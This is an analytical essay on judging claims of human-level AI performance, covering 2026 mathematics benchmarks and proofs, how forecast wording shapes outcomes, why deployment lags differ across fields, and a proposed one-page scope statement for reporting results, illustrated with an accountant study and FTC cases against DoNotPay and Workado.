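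The systems fell short of the mathematicians who had supplied the problems, but the headline about humans outperforming AI rests on an unusual baseline. The human score was ten out of ten because the organisers accepted only problems that someone had already solved. Nobody gave all ten to a single mathematician with a 24-hour limit. The selection also worked against AI, because the mathematicians had first tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models had solved none of the ten that reached the benchmark. The rules excluded unreleased models, so the result also understated what the companies could do in private.

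In other respects the test was easy on AI, because every problem had a proof of at most eight pages and someone had already chosen the question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but know of no way to test whether AI can do it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the problems AI failed to solve tended to be further from the existing literature. A sceptic could reasonably have concluded that AI was good at adapting known proofs and would not solve famous open problems for a long time.

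Other evidence from that spring suggested a shorter lag. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians collected 100 research-level questions with known answers. Five models tried each question once and left 41 unsolved. Twenty attempts by each of three models reduced this to 16, and a few attempts by two models that think for longer reduced it to two. More computing therefore closed most of the apparent gap, with no need to wait for better models. These counts treat a question as solved if any attempt succeeded.

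First Proof's next round, in October, measured the same kind of work again. The best system solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than in June, according to First Proof (2026). At least one system solved each problem, although First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. Two extra problems out of ten could be luck, but the improvement is consistent with what happened outside the test.

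### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the result "an incredible accomplishment". In October the company released 372 papers on open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) defended that release against critics who asked what practical use the results had.

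Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

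Almost nobody had forecast this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the expected date for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2035 just beforehand, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Some of those predictions were stale, as Mowshowitz notes, so the real consensus was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it estimated 0.05%. About three months before the proof, Anthropic had also reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it found a related result, so the failed attempt was poor evidence that a proof was far off.

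People who dismissed the Olympiad gold as narrow were right that it didn't demonstrate research ability. But anyone who concluded that AI would need a decade to develop that ability was badly wrong. AI solved Navier–Stokes 14 months after the gold and the Riemann hypothesis after 16. Anyone who took the June First Proof results to mean that famous problems would stay unsolved for years was proved wrong within five months.

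In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) accuses people who keep dismissing such results of moving the goalposts. He recalls that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have accepted an AI solution to a Millennium Problem as a serious warning sign.

There is still reason for caution about what the proofs show, because a company that tries thousands of problems can publish only the ones that suit its system. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, and that 63% of the 372 were full solutions. AI therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reported that its best agent had resolved nine of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, or 2.5%. These rates are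 very high by historical standards, but a list of successes alone would not show how often AI still fails.

The Riemann hypothesis is much harder to dismiss as a milestone chosen afterwards because AI happened to find it easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that it was the result people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) objects instead that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim, but he also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence about an expert working with AI. The October First Proof round is better evidence about AI working alone because it allowed no human input. The best system still solved nine problems.

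### What the question asked

Whether a forecast came true can depend on details of its wording that few readers remember. For example, Marcus's objection would matter a great deal if the forecast was about AI proving the Riemann hypothesis by itself, but it would be irrelevant if the forecast was about when somebody would prove it.

The 2025 Olympiad gives a cleaner example. In 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at 8% and of solving the hardest problem at 4%. OpenAI's model scored 35 by completely solving five problems, but it missed the hardest one. AI had reached only the gold milestone, though many people would have taken either to mean "AI is as good as the best students".

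A milestone can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure before AI reaches it. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to know that "it" means the trophy. By 2019, several systems scored above 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accept that AI had beaten the test but not that it had acquired the common sense the test was meant to require. A forecaster who correctly predicted that AI would pass the test by 2020 could still have been wrong to expect it to have common sense by then.

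More careful wording can prevent this. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when AI would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019 but did not meet that milestone as worded, though someone reading only a headline would have thought it did. It received data from the game's software instead of video, and its ranking didn't show that it could beat the best players.

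Small changes of wording can also move expert forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply:

| What machines could do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
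| Every task | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. The researchers may have thought of short, separate tasks in the first case and whole jobs, with their context and responsibility, in the second. Anyone who quotes only one of these dates as "when experts expect human-level AI" leaves out most of the disagreement. A safer approach is to ask separately about the milestone and the wider activity it is supposed to represent, then compare the answers.

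### Why some lags are longer

Radiology, driving and mathematics differ in at least five ways that could affect the lag:

| | Radiology | Driving | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a computer check the answer? | Rarely | Partly, in simulation | Yes, in a language like Lean |
| Are rare mistakes dangerous? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it involve physical work? | Some | Yes | No |
| Does it need official approval? | Yes | Yes | No |
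| Does it depend on unwritten context? | Often | Sometimes | Less |
| Lag after the milestone | Over eight years so far | 13 years to the first public service | 14 to 16 months |

Checkable answers shorten the lag because developers can train a system on millions of attempts, rewarding the ones that pass, and users can discard the failures. OpenAI's system could fail on nine problems out of ten and still produce 372 results, whereas a self-driving car that handled one junction in ten would be useless. Checking also makes it safe to rely on the answers that pass. Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results have needed retracting, all of them without Lean certificates.

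Rare dangerous cases have the opposite effect, because it takes a long time to collect evidence about them. Suppose human drivers have λ fatal crashes per mile. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is safer, it has to drive m miles without a fatal crash, where

$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad m \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes m about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

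Training data for physical work is slower to collect, because a robot can't practise a million times overnight as a program can. Approval adds time even after a system is good enough. Unwritten context widens the remaining gap, since the knowledge a system needs may exist only in the heads of the people it would replace.

Three cases can't show which of these reasons matters most, especially as all five point the same way for mathematics. Other lags in this field fit only loosely. Image classifiers took about five years to go from Microsoft's 2015 claim to matching the best person under fairer scoring, although the task involves no physical work or official approval. Translation, which a computer can't reliably check, took roughly six years to go from the 2018 claim to ties with professionals in several language pairs. The reasons help only in judging whether to expect months or many years.

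Even within mathematics, AI is progressing more slowly on the parts that a computer can't check. In October, First Proof's referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and that the exposition was generally weak. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to understand and simplify the Riemann proof.

### Forecasts about researchers' jobs

In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI considers the question for its own researchers. Three of the five reasons favour a short lag, because their work is digital, needs no licence and rarely endangers anyone. The other two favour a longer one, because no program can check whether a finding is important or a chart is clear, and much of an Epoch article's quality depends on the organisation's taste and past decisions. AI will therefore probably take over data analysis well before research judgement. The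 November results fit this. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the employee standard on any task. This evidence suggests that the lag will be closer to that of mathematics than radiology.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, makes a bolder forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

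Much of AI research suits a short lag, because a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. But a speed-up is itself a milestone that covers only part of the job. If AI does a share a of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Automating half the work (a = 50%) is enough to double the speed, and even a fivefold speed-up leaves people with a fifth of the work. If that fifth is deciding which experiments are worth running, it may be the hardest part to check and the last part AI learns. The observed speed-up is good evidence that AI is useful in research, but weaker evidence about when it will replace the best researchers.

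But faster AI research would shorten other lags by raising r. Suppose a job needs six more years of AI progress at the current speed, followed by three years of trials and approval. If research becomes three times as fast, the six years shrink to two but trials and approval still take three, so the total falls from nine years to five. Future lags could therefore be shorter than past ones in radiology and driving, though mainly in the part of the delay that comes from what AI can't yet do.

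The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. "Virtually all" covers far more than AI research, including tasks where rare cases are dangerous and tasks that depend on unwritten context, so the forecast can come true only if several lags are all short. The record in mathematics is a good reason not to dismiss it. The forecast would be more convincing if it gave separate dates for tasks a computer can check and tasks it can't, because their lags have differed so much.

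## Reporting a result so that its scope is visible

Checking a human-level claim mostly means recovering facts that the testers already had, such as how they chose the tasks and how many runs they threw away. They could publish those facts next to the score, in a scope statement of about one page. The combination of fields proposed below isn't an established standard, but its parts come from standards that AI researchers, medical journals and regulators already use:

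1. The activity named in the claim, and the tasks a reader would take it to include.
2. How the testers chose the tasks, and the larger set they chose from.
3. Each exclusion rule, with the number of tasks, runs or cases it removed.
4. The system's version, tools and limits, and what the graders checked.
5. The number of attempts, and the score over all cases as well as over the cases that counted.
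6. The people: who they were, how many took part and how they worked.
7. Results for each kind of task, with their uncertainty.
8. The parts of the activity that nobody tested.
9. The widest sentence that the evidence supports.

### Where the fields come from

Medical device regulation already requires something like the first and last fields. The FDA authorises a device for stated indications for use, which describe the condition and patients the device is meant for. The 2018 indications for IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, cover adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, and they name the camera. A clinic can tell that the authorisation doesn't cover children or photographs from other cameras.

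*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card lists the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, which is a precedent for naming the untested parts of an activity. It also gives separate results for relevant groups and conditions.

STARD-AI, a 2025 guideline for studies of diagnostic AI, is the best precedent for reporting how testers chose and excluded cases. It extends STARD, an older medical guideline under which researchers should report how they selected patients and how they handled results that nobody could interpret. STARD also calls for a diagram that accounts for everyone who entered the study. The 33 patients whose photographs IDx-DR rejected would appear in such a diagram even if the headline accuracy left them out.

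In their accounting benchmark, Benchek and colleagues give a run zero if it fails because of the model and exclude it from all results if it fails for an outside reason. They also report how the exclusions affect the number of tasks each model covers. A model that reaches the limit of 500 steps or 5 million tokens is told to submit its answer, and gets zero if it doesn't.

The STREAM standard for model reports, which covers chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to report how they set up the model and how many times they ran it. These details can matter for some models and not others. Benchek and colleagues found that raising the budget from $1 to $50 per task helped only the models that used enough tokens to be held back by the tighter limits. Software built for accounting agents added just 1.2 percentage points on average. Removing the 5-million-token limit slightly lowered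 the scores of the three models they tested without it.

The checklist by Wei and colleagues, which covers how to design, carry out and report a human baseline, is the natural model for the field on human participants. That field should include the number of people and whether they worked on the same tasks as the AI.

In *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to break down their results and release the result for every test item. On the accounting benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 averages 48.0%, but scores 53.2% on reconciliations and 38.1% on schedules and accruals. A firm that wants help with accruals should use the lower figure. With item-level results, it could also group the tasks in ways that the testers had not considered.

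The closest precedent for the whole page is the one-page record by Hua and colleagues. It has four fields: the activity that the benchmark represents, the setting, the product that the work requires, and the part of that product that the score checks. If the score misses a requirement, the next step depends on where the requirement comes from:

- If the task or the benchmark's own claim includes it, the testers should add a check or make a narrower claim.
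- If it comes only from the wider job, the score remains valid for the original claim, and the testers should state where broader claims stop.

Managing a grant includes drafting documents, signing them off and archiving them. A GDPval task that leaves out the last two steps can still be a sound test of drafting.

### The statement for the accountant study

Barton's article provides most of the entries for Mercor's comparison of accountants and AI. "Not given" means the article omits the information, though the longer paper it links to may include it.

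| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity named | The work of junior accountants, which includes closing the books, preparing tax returns and dealing with clients |
| Choice of tasks | Four month-end-close scenarios, simplified from tasks written to stump AI; how Mercor picked these four is not given |
| Exclusions | Not given |
| System and grading | Claude Opus 5, with a company's files; graders checked a table of results against a list of criteria |
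| Attempts and scores | 20 attempts by Claude, all at 100%; whether any others were left out is not given |
| People | 12 licensed accountants, working without AI or colleagues; average score about 37% |
| Results by kind of task | One kind only; the accountants ranged from 0% to about 90% |
| Not tested | Client communication, asking the right questions, and knowledge built up by working at a company |
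| Widest sentence | On four simplified month-end exercises, leading AI models score far higher than licensed accountants working alone |

The article gives no margin of error for the accountants' average, but the range is enough to put a limit on it. If n people's scores lie between 0 and 90 and average 37, their sample variance is at most

$$s^2 \le \frac{n}{n-1}\,(90-37)(37-0)$$

For 12 people, this makes the standard deviation at most about 46 points. The usual 95% confidence interval then extends at most 29 points either side of the average, from about 8% to 66%. Claude's 100% is far above even this widest possible interval. Chance variation among the accountants therefore can't explain the AI's lead, though recruiting them in an unrepresentative way could still explain some of it.

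To find the widest supported sentence, a tester can start with exactly what happened and widen one part at a time:

| What happened | Wider wording | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 scored 100% | Leading AI models score near 100% | Yes, several recent models did |
| The AI beat these 12 accountants | It beats accountants with similar experience | Probably, if the 12 were typical |
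| The test used four simplified exercises | It covered month-end work | No, four exercises are too few |
| The accountants worked alone from files | They worked as they would in an office | No, they had no colleagues or background knowledge |

A claim of near-perfect results on simplified month-end work needs the word "simplified". Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best score on the full accounting benchmark is still only 71.5%, which counts against making the same claim about month-end work in general.

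A fair headline could be "AI Beats Accountants on Four Month-End Exercises". It is two words longer than "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", but it needs no qualifications and drops the misleading word "junior".

Hua and colleagues' rule would require Mercor to test client communication or narrow its original headline, which covers the work of junior accountants. The new headline covers only the exercises, so the rule allows the study to omit that test.

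The statement also needs a date. Barton reports that the best models fell short of the accountants' average only 18 months earlier. OpenAI's o3 passed that average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Someone who relied on a careful statement from early 2025 would now greatly underestimate how well AI does on these exercises.

The article's short description in search results also needs checking. In this case, it understates the AI's advantage, describing AI as "10x cheaper" when the article's chart gives a ratio of 49.

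### A result that supports a strong claim

Writing out the scope doesn't always weaken a claim. Waymo could fill in most of the fields well for its comparison of robotaxis with human drivers. The tested driving comes from a working taxi service within its operational design domain, not a few chosen demonstrations, and the human crash rates come from the same areas.

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles implies about 182 crashes over 271.3 million miles. The human rate of 3.77 implies about 1,023 over the same distance. If crashes occur at random, the 95% range for Waymo's count is about 155 to 208, a reduction of 80% to 85% from the human rate.

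That range omits the uncertainty in the human rate, which is probably larger. Insurance industry researchers counted a broader set of crashes over fewer miles and found a 68% reduction. A cautious tester could still write: "On surface streets in the five metropolitan areas studied, Waymo's driverless cars have fewer than half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers."

This is a strong claim about an important activity, and it doesn't need "may" or "could". The field for untested conditions would list freeways and snow, and the field for people would list the average driver as the baseline.

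### Whether testers follow reporting standards

Voluntary standards have a mixed record. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, including whether the developers give a human score, explain how to interpret the results and report statistical uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks didn't report whether differences in their results were statistically significant, and most didn't make their results easy to replicate.

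The scoring shows why adding up a checklist can mislead. Reviewers gave 15 points for meeting a criterion in full and none for ignoring it, and Reuel and colleagues treat an average of 10 as reasonably good. A benchmark could fully meet ten of the 14 criteria for its design, ignore the other four and still average 10.7. The missing four could include the human score and any advice on interpreting the results. Good marks elsewhere can't make up for those omissions when the benchmark is used to support a human-level claim.

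Medicine has had longer to find out whether reporting guidelines work. In 2014, Korevaar and colleagues combined six comparisons of diagnostic studies from before and after the original STARD guideline. On average, the later studies reported about 1.4 more of the guideline's 25 items. Some of this small improvement might have happened without the guideline.

STREAM, STARD-AI and the checklist by Wei and colleagues all date from 2025, so it is too early to judge them in the same way. Journals, leaderboards and large customers could make them more effective by refusing results that lack the main fields. Testers who want to publish a score or sell a product would then have a reason to fill those fields in.

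Good technical reporting also doesn't guarantee a good headline. Benchek and colleagues, who work at Mercor, describe their benchmark in detail, yet the company gave the accountant study a headline much broader than its tasks. Whoever writes the headline should have to start from the broadest sentence the results support, so that readers don't have to search the text for the limits.

### What advertising law can enforce

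The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company advertises an AI product without adequate evidence for its claims. It brought a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer and didn't hire lawyers to check the quality of the service's legal work.

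DoNotPay's website displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the product favourably with human lawyers. According to a statement published by the FTC, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted for young people.

DoNotPay settled the case without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also bars DoNotPay from claiming that a product performs a professional service as well as a professional would, unless the company has reliable evidence. The order lists accounting, translation and medicine among these services.

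The ban covers claims made "expressly or by implication". What an advertisement implies depends on how a customer would understand it, which is close to the idea of claimed tasks. If DoNotPay sold an AI accountant, a study like Mercor's would support a claim about month-end exercises well, but it probably wouldn't be enough to support a claim that the product does accounting as well as an accountant.

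In the other case, a company's claim covered a much wider range of text than its product was built for. Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing, and that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text.

The scope of the official's coin-toss comparison also needs checking. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the 53% as accuracy on non-academic text generated by AI. If the test included no human writing, it couldn't measure how often the tool mislabeled human writing as AI-generated. A tool that caught 53% of AI texts and made no mistakes on human ones would correctly classify 76.5% of an even mix. That is much better than a coin toss but far below 98%, so Workado's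 claim fails whether the 53% applies to all text or only to AI-generated text.

The final FTC's *Decision and Order*, from August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. The company must also keep records of:

- where the test data came from and how it was distributed;
- why that distribution suits the ways customers will use the product;
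- what the company did to keep training data out of the test;
- any evidence that contradicts the claim.

The second item comes close to requiring a justification of coverage. But the regulator can demand these records, while customers may never see them. The proposed order would also have required Workado to describe its evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision on a "public statement".

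Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the tool's effectiveness on its website. The agency declined, saying the order already adequately addressed the conduct in the complaint. A public scope statement would give customers some of what those groups wanted.

Each violation of a final order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. But these orders bind only the companies named in them and concern the marketing and sale of products, so they don't directly govern newspaper headlines or claims in research papers. Both cases also settled, so no court ruled on how much testing a claim of human-level performance needs.

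### Objections to the proposal

Evidence from health research suggests that the original wording of a result matters, even though journalists may drop even careful qualifications. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated what an animal study implied for people, 86% of the stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. This is a correlation, but it suggests that much of the exaggeration begins before a journalist is involved. The researchers also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

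The safest place to state a result's limit is in the claim itself. A journalist who shortens "AI beats accountants on four month-end exercises, but other work remains untested" will probably cut the second half, leaving an accurate claim. "AI beats accountants, according to a test of four exercises" is riskier, because cutting its second half leaves only "AI beats accountants".

Critics can also object, correctly, that nobody can list everything an accountant or a lawyer does, but an incomplete list can still expose large omissions. Even a quick comparison with O\*NET would show that the accountant study tested no tax work. Mercor used the same catalogue to find that benchmarks cover many of the tasks lawyers do but very few of those done by legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. Mercor calls its results provisional, and testers could describe their lists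 the same way.

Some claims, such as human-level "understanding", have no workable list, so a tester can't fill in the first field. The tester should name the test instead, for example "answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs", which makes the headline less exciting but keeps all the evidence.

Full disclosure could also help developers train their systems for the test. The statement only requires testers to describe how they chose the questions, not to publish them. Benchek and colleagues keep their 160 scored tasks private but publish ten others from a separate simulated company, with files and grading criteria, which lets outsiders see what the work looks like.

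Keeping the answer key private still prevents outsiders from checking it. The item-level results that Burnell and colleagues want are also harder to use if the items are hidden. An independent auditor who can see the items and the key could help, much as the FTC can inspect Workado's records without publishing them. Even a description of the task types gives developers something to train for, so testers who want to measure performance on new work will need to keep writing new tasks.

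Small research groups may reasonably worry about cost. Most of the fields record decisions that the testers have already made, but gathering better evidence is expensive. Running a model eight times on each of 160 tasks could cost up to $6,400 with a limit of $5 per attempt, or $64,000 with a limit of $50. A group that can afford only one run can still complete the statement by writing "one attempt per task" and claiming less.

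The stronger a group's claim, the greater its obligation to compare the AI with people, whatever the group's size. A small university team that reports only an AI's score doesn't need to hire accountants, but a company that says its product beats accountants does need a fair comparison with some.

### If there is room for only three fields

The three details to keep are how the testers chose the tasks, the attempts with both scores, and the people tested with their working conditions. Outsiders usually can't recover these details, but they can work out much of what was left out if they know which tasks were tested. The two scores also partly replace the list of exclusions, because a large difference between them shows that the excluded cases matter.

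Leaving out the widest supported sentence is a loss because many people will read nothing else. But testers can write that sentence badly or dishonestly, and a reader who has the other three fields may be able to correct it. Without the facts in those fields, even a modest-sounding sentence is much harder to check.

The three fields would have exposed problems in very different cases. Workado would have had to state which kinds of text supported its 98% figure. IDx-DR's trial would have reported a second, lower sensitivity, with the rejected patients counted as errors. DoNotPay would have had to leave the field for human lawyers blank.
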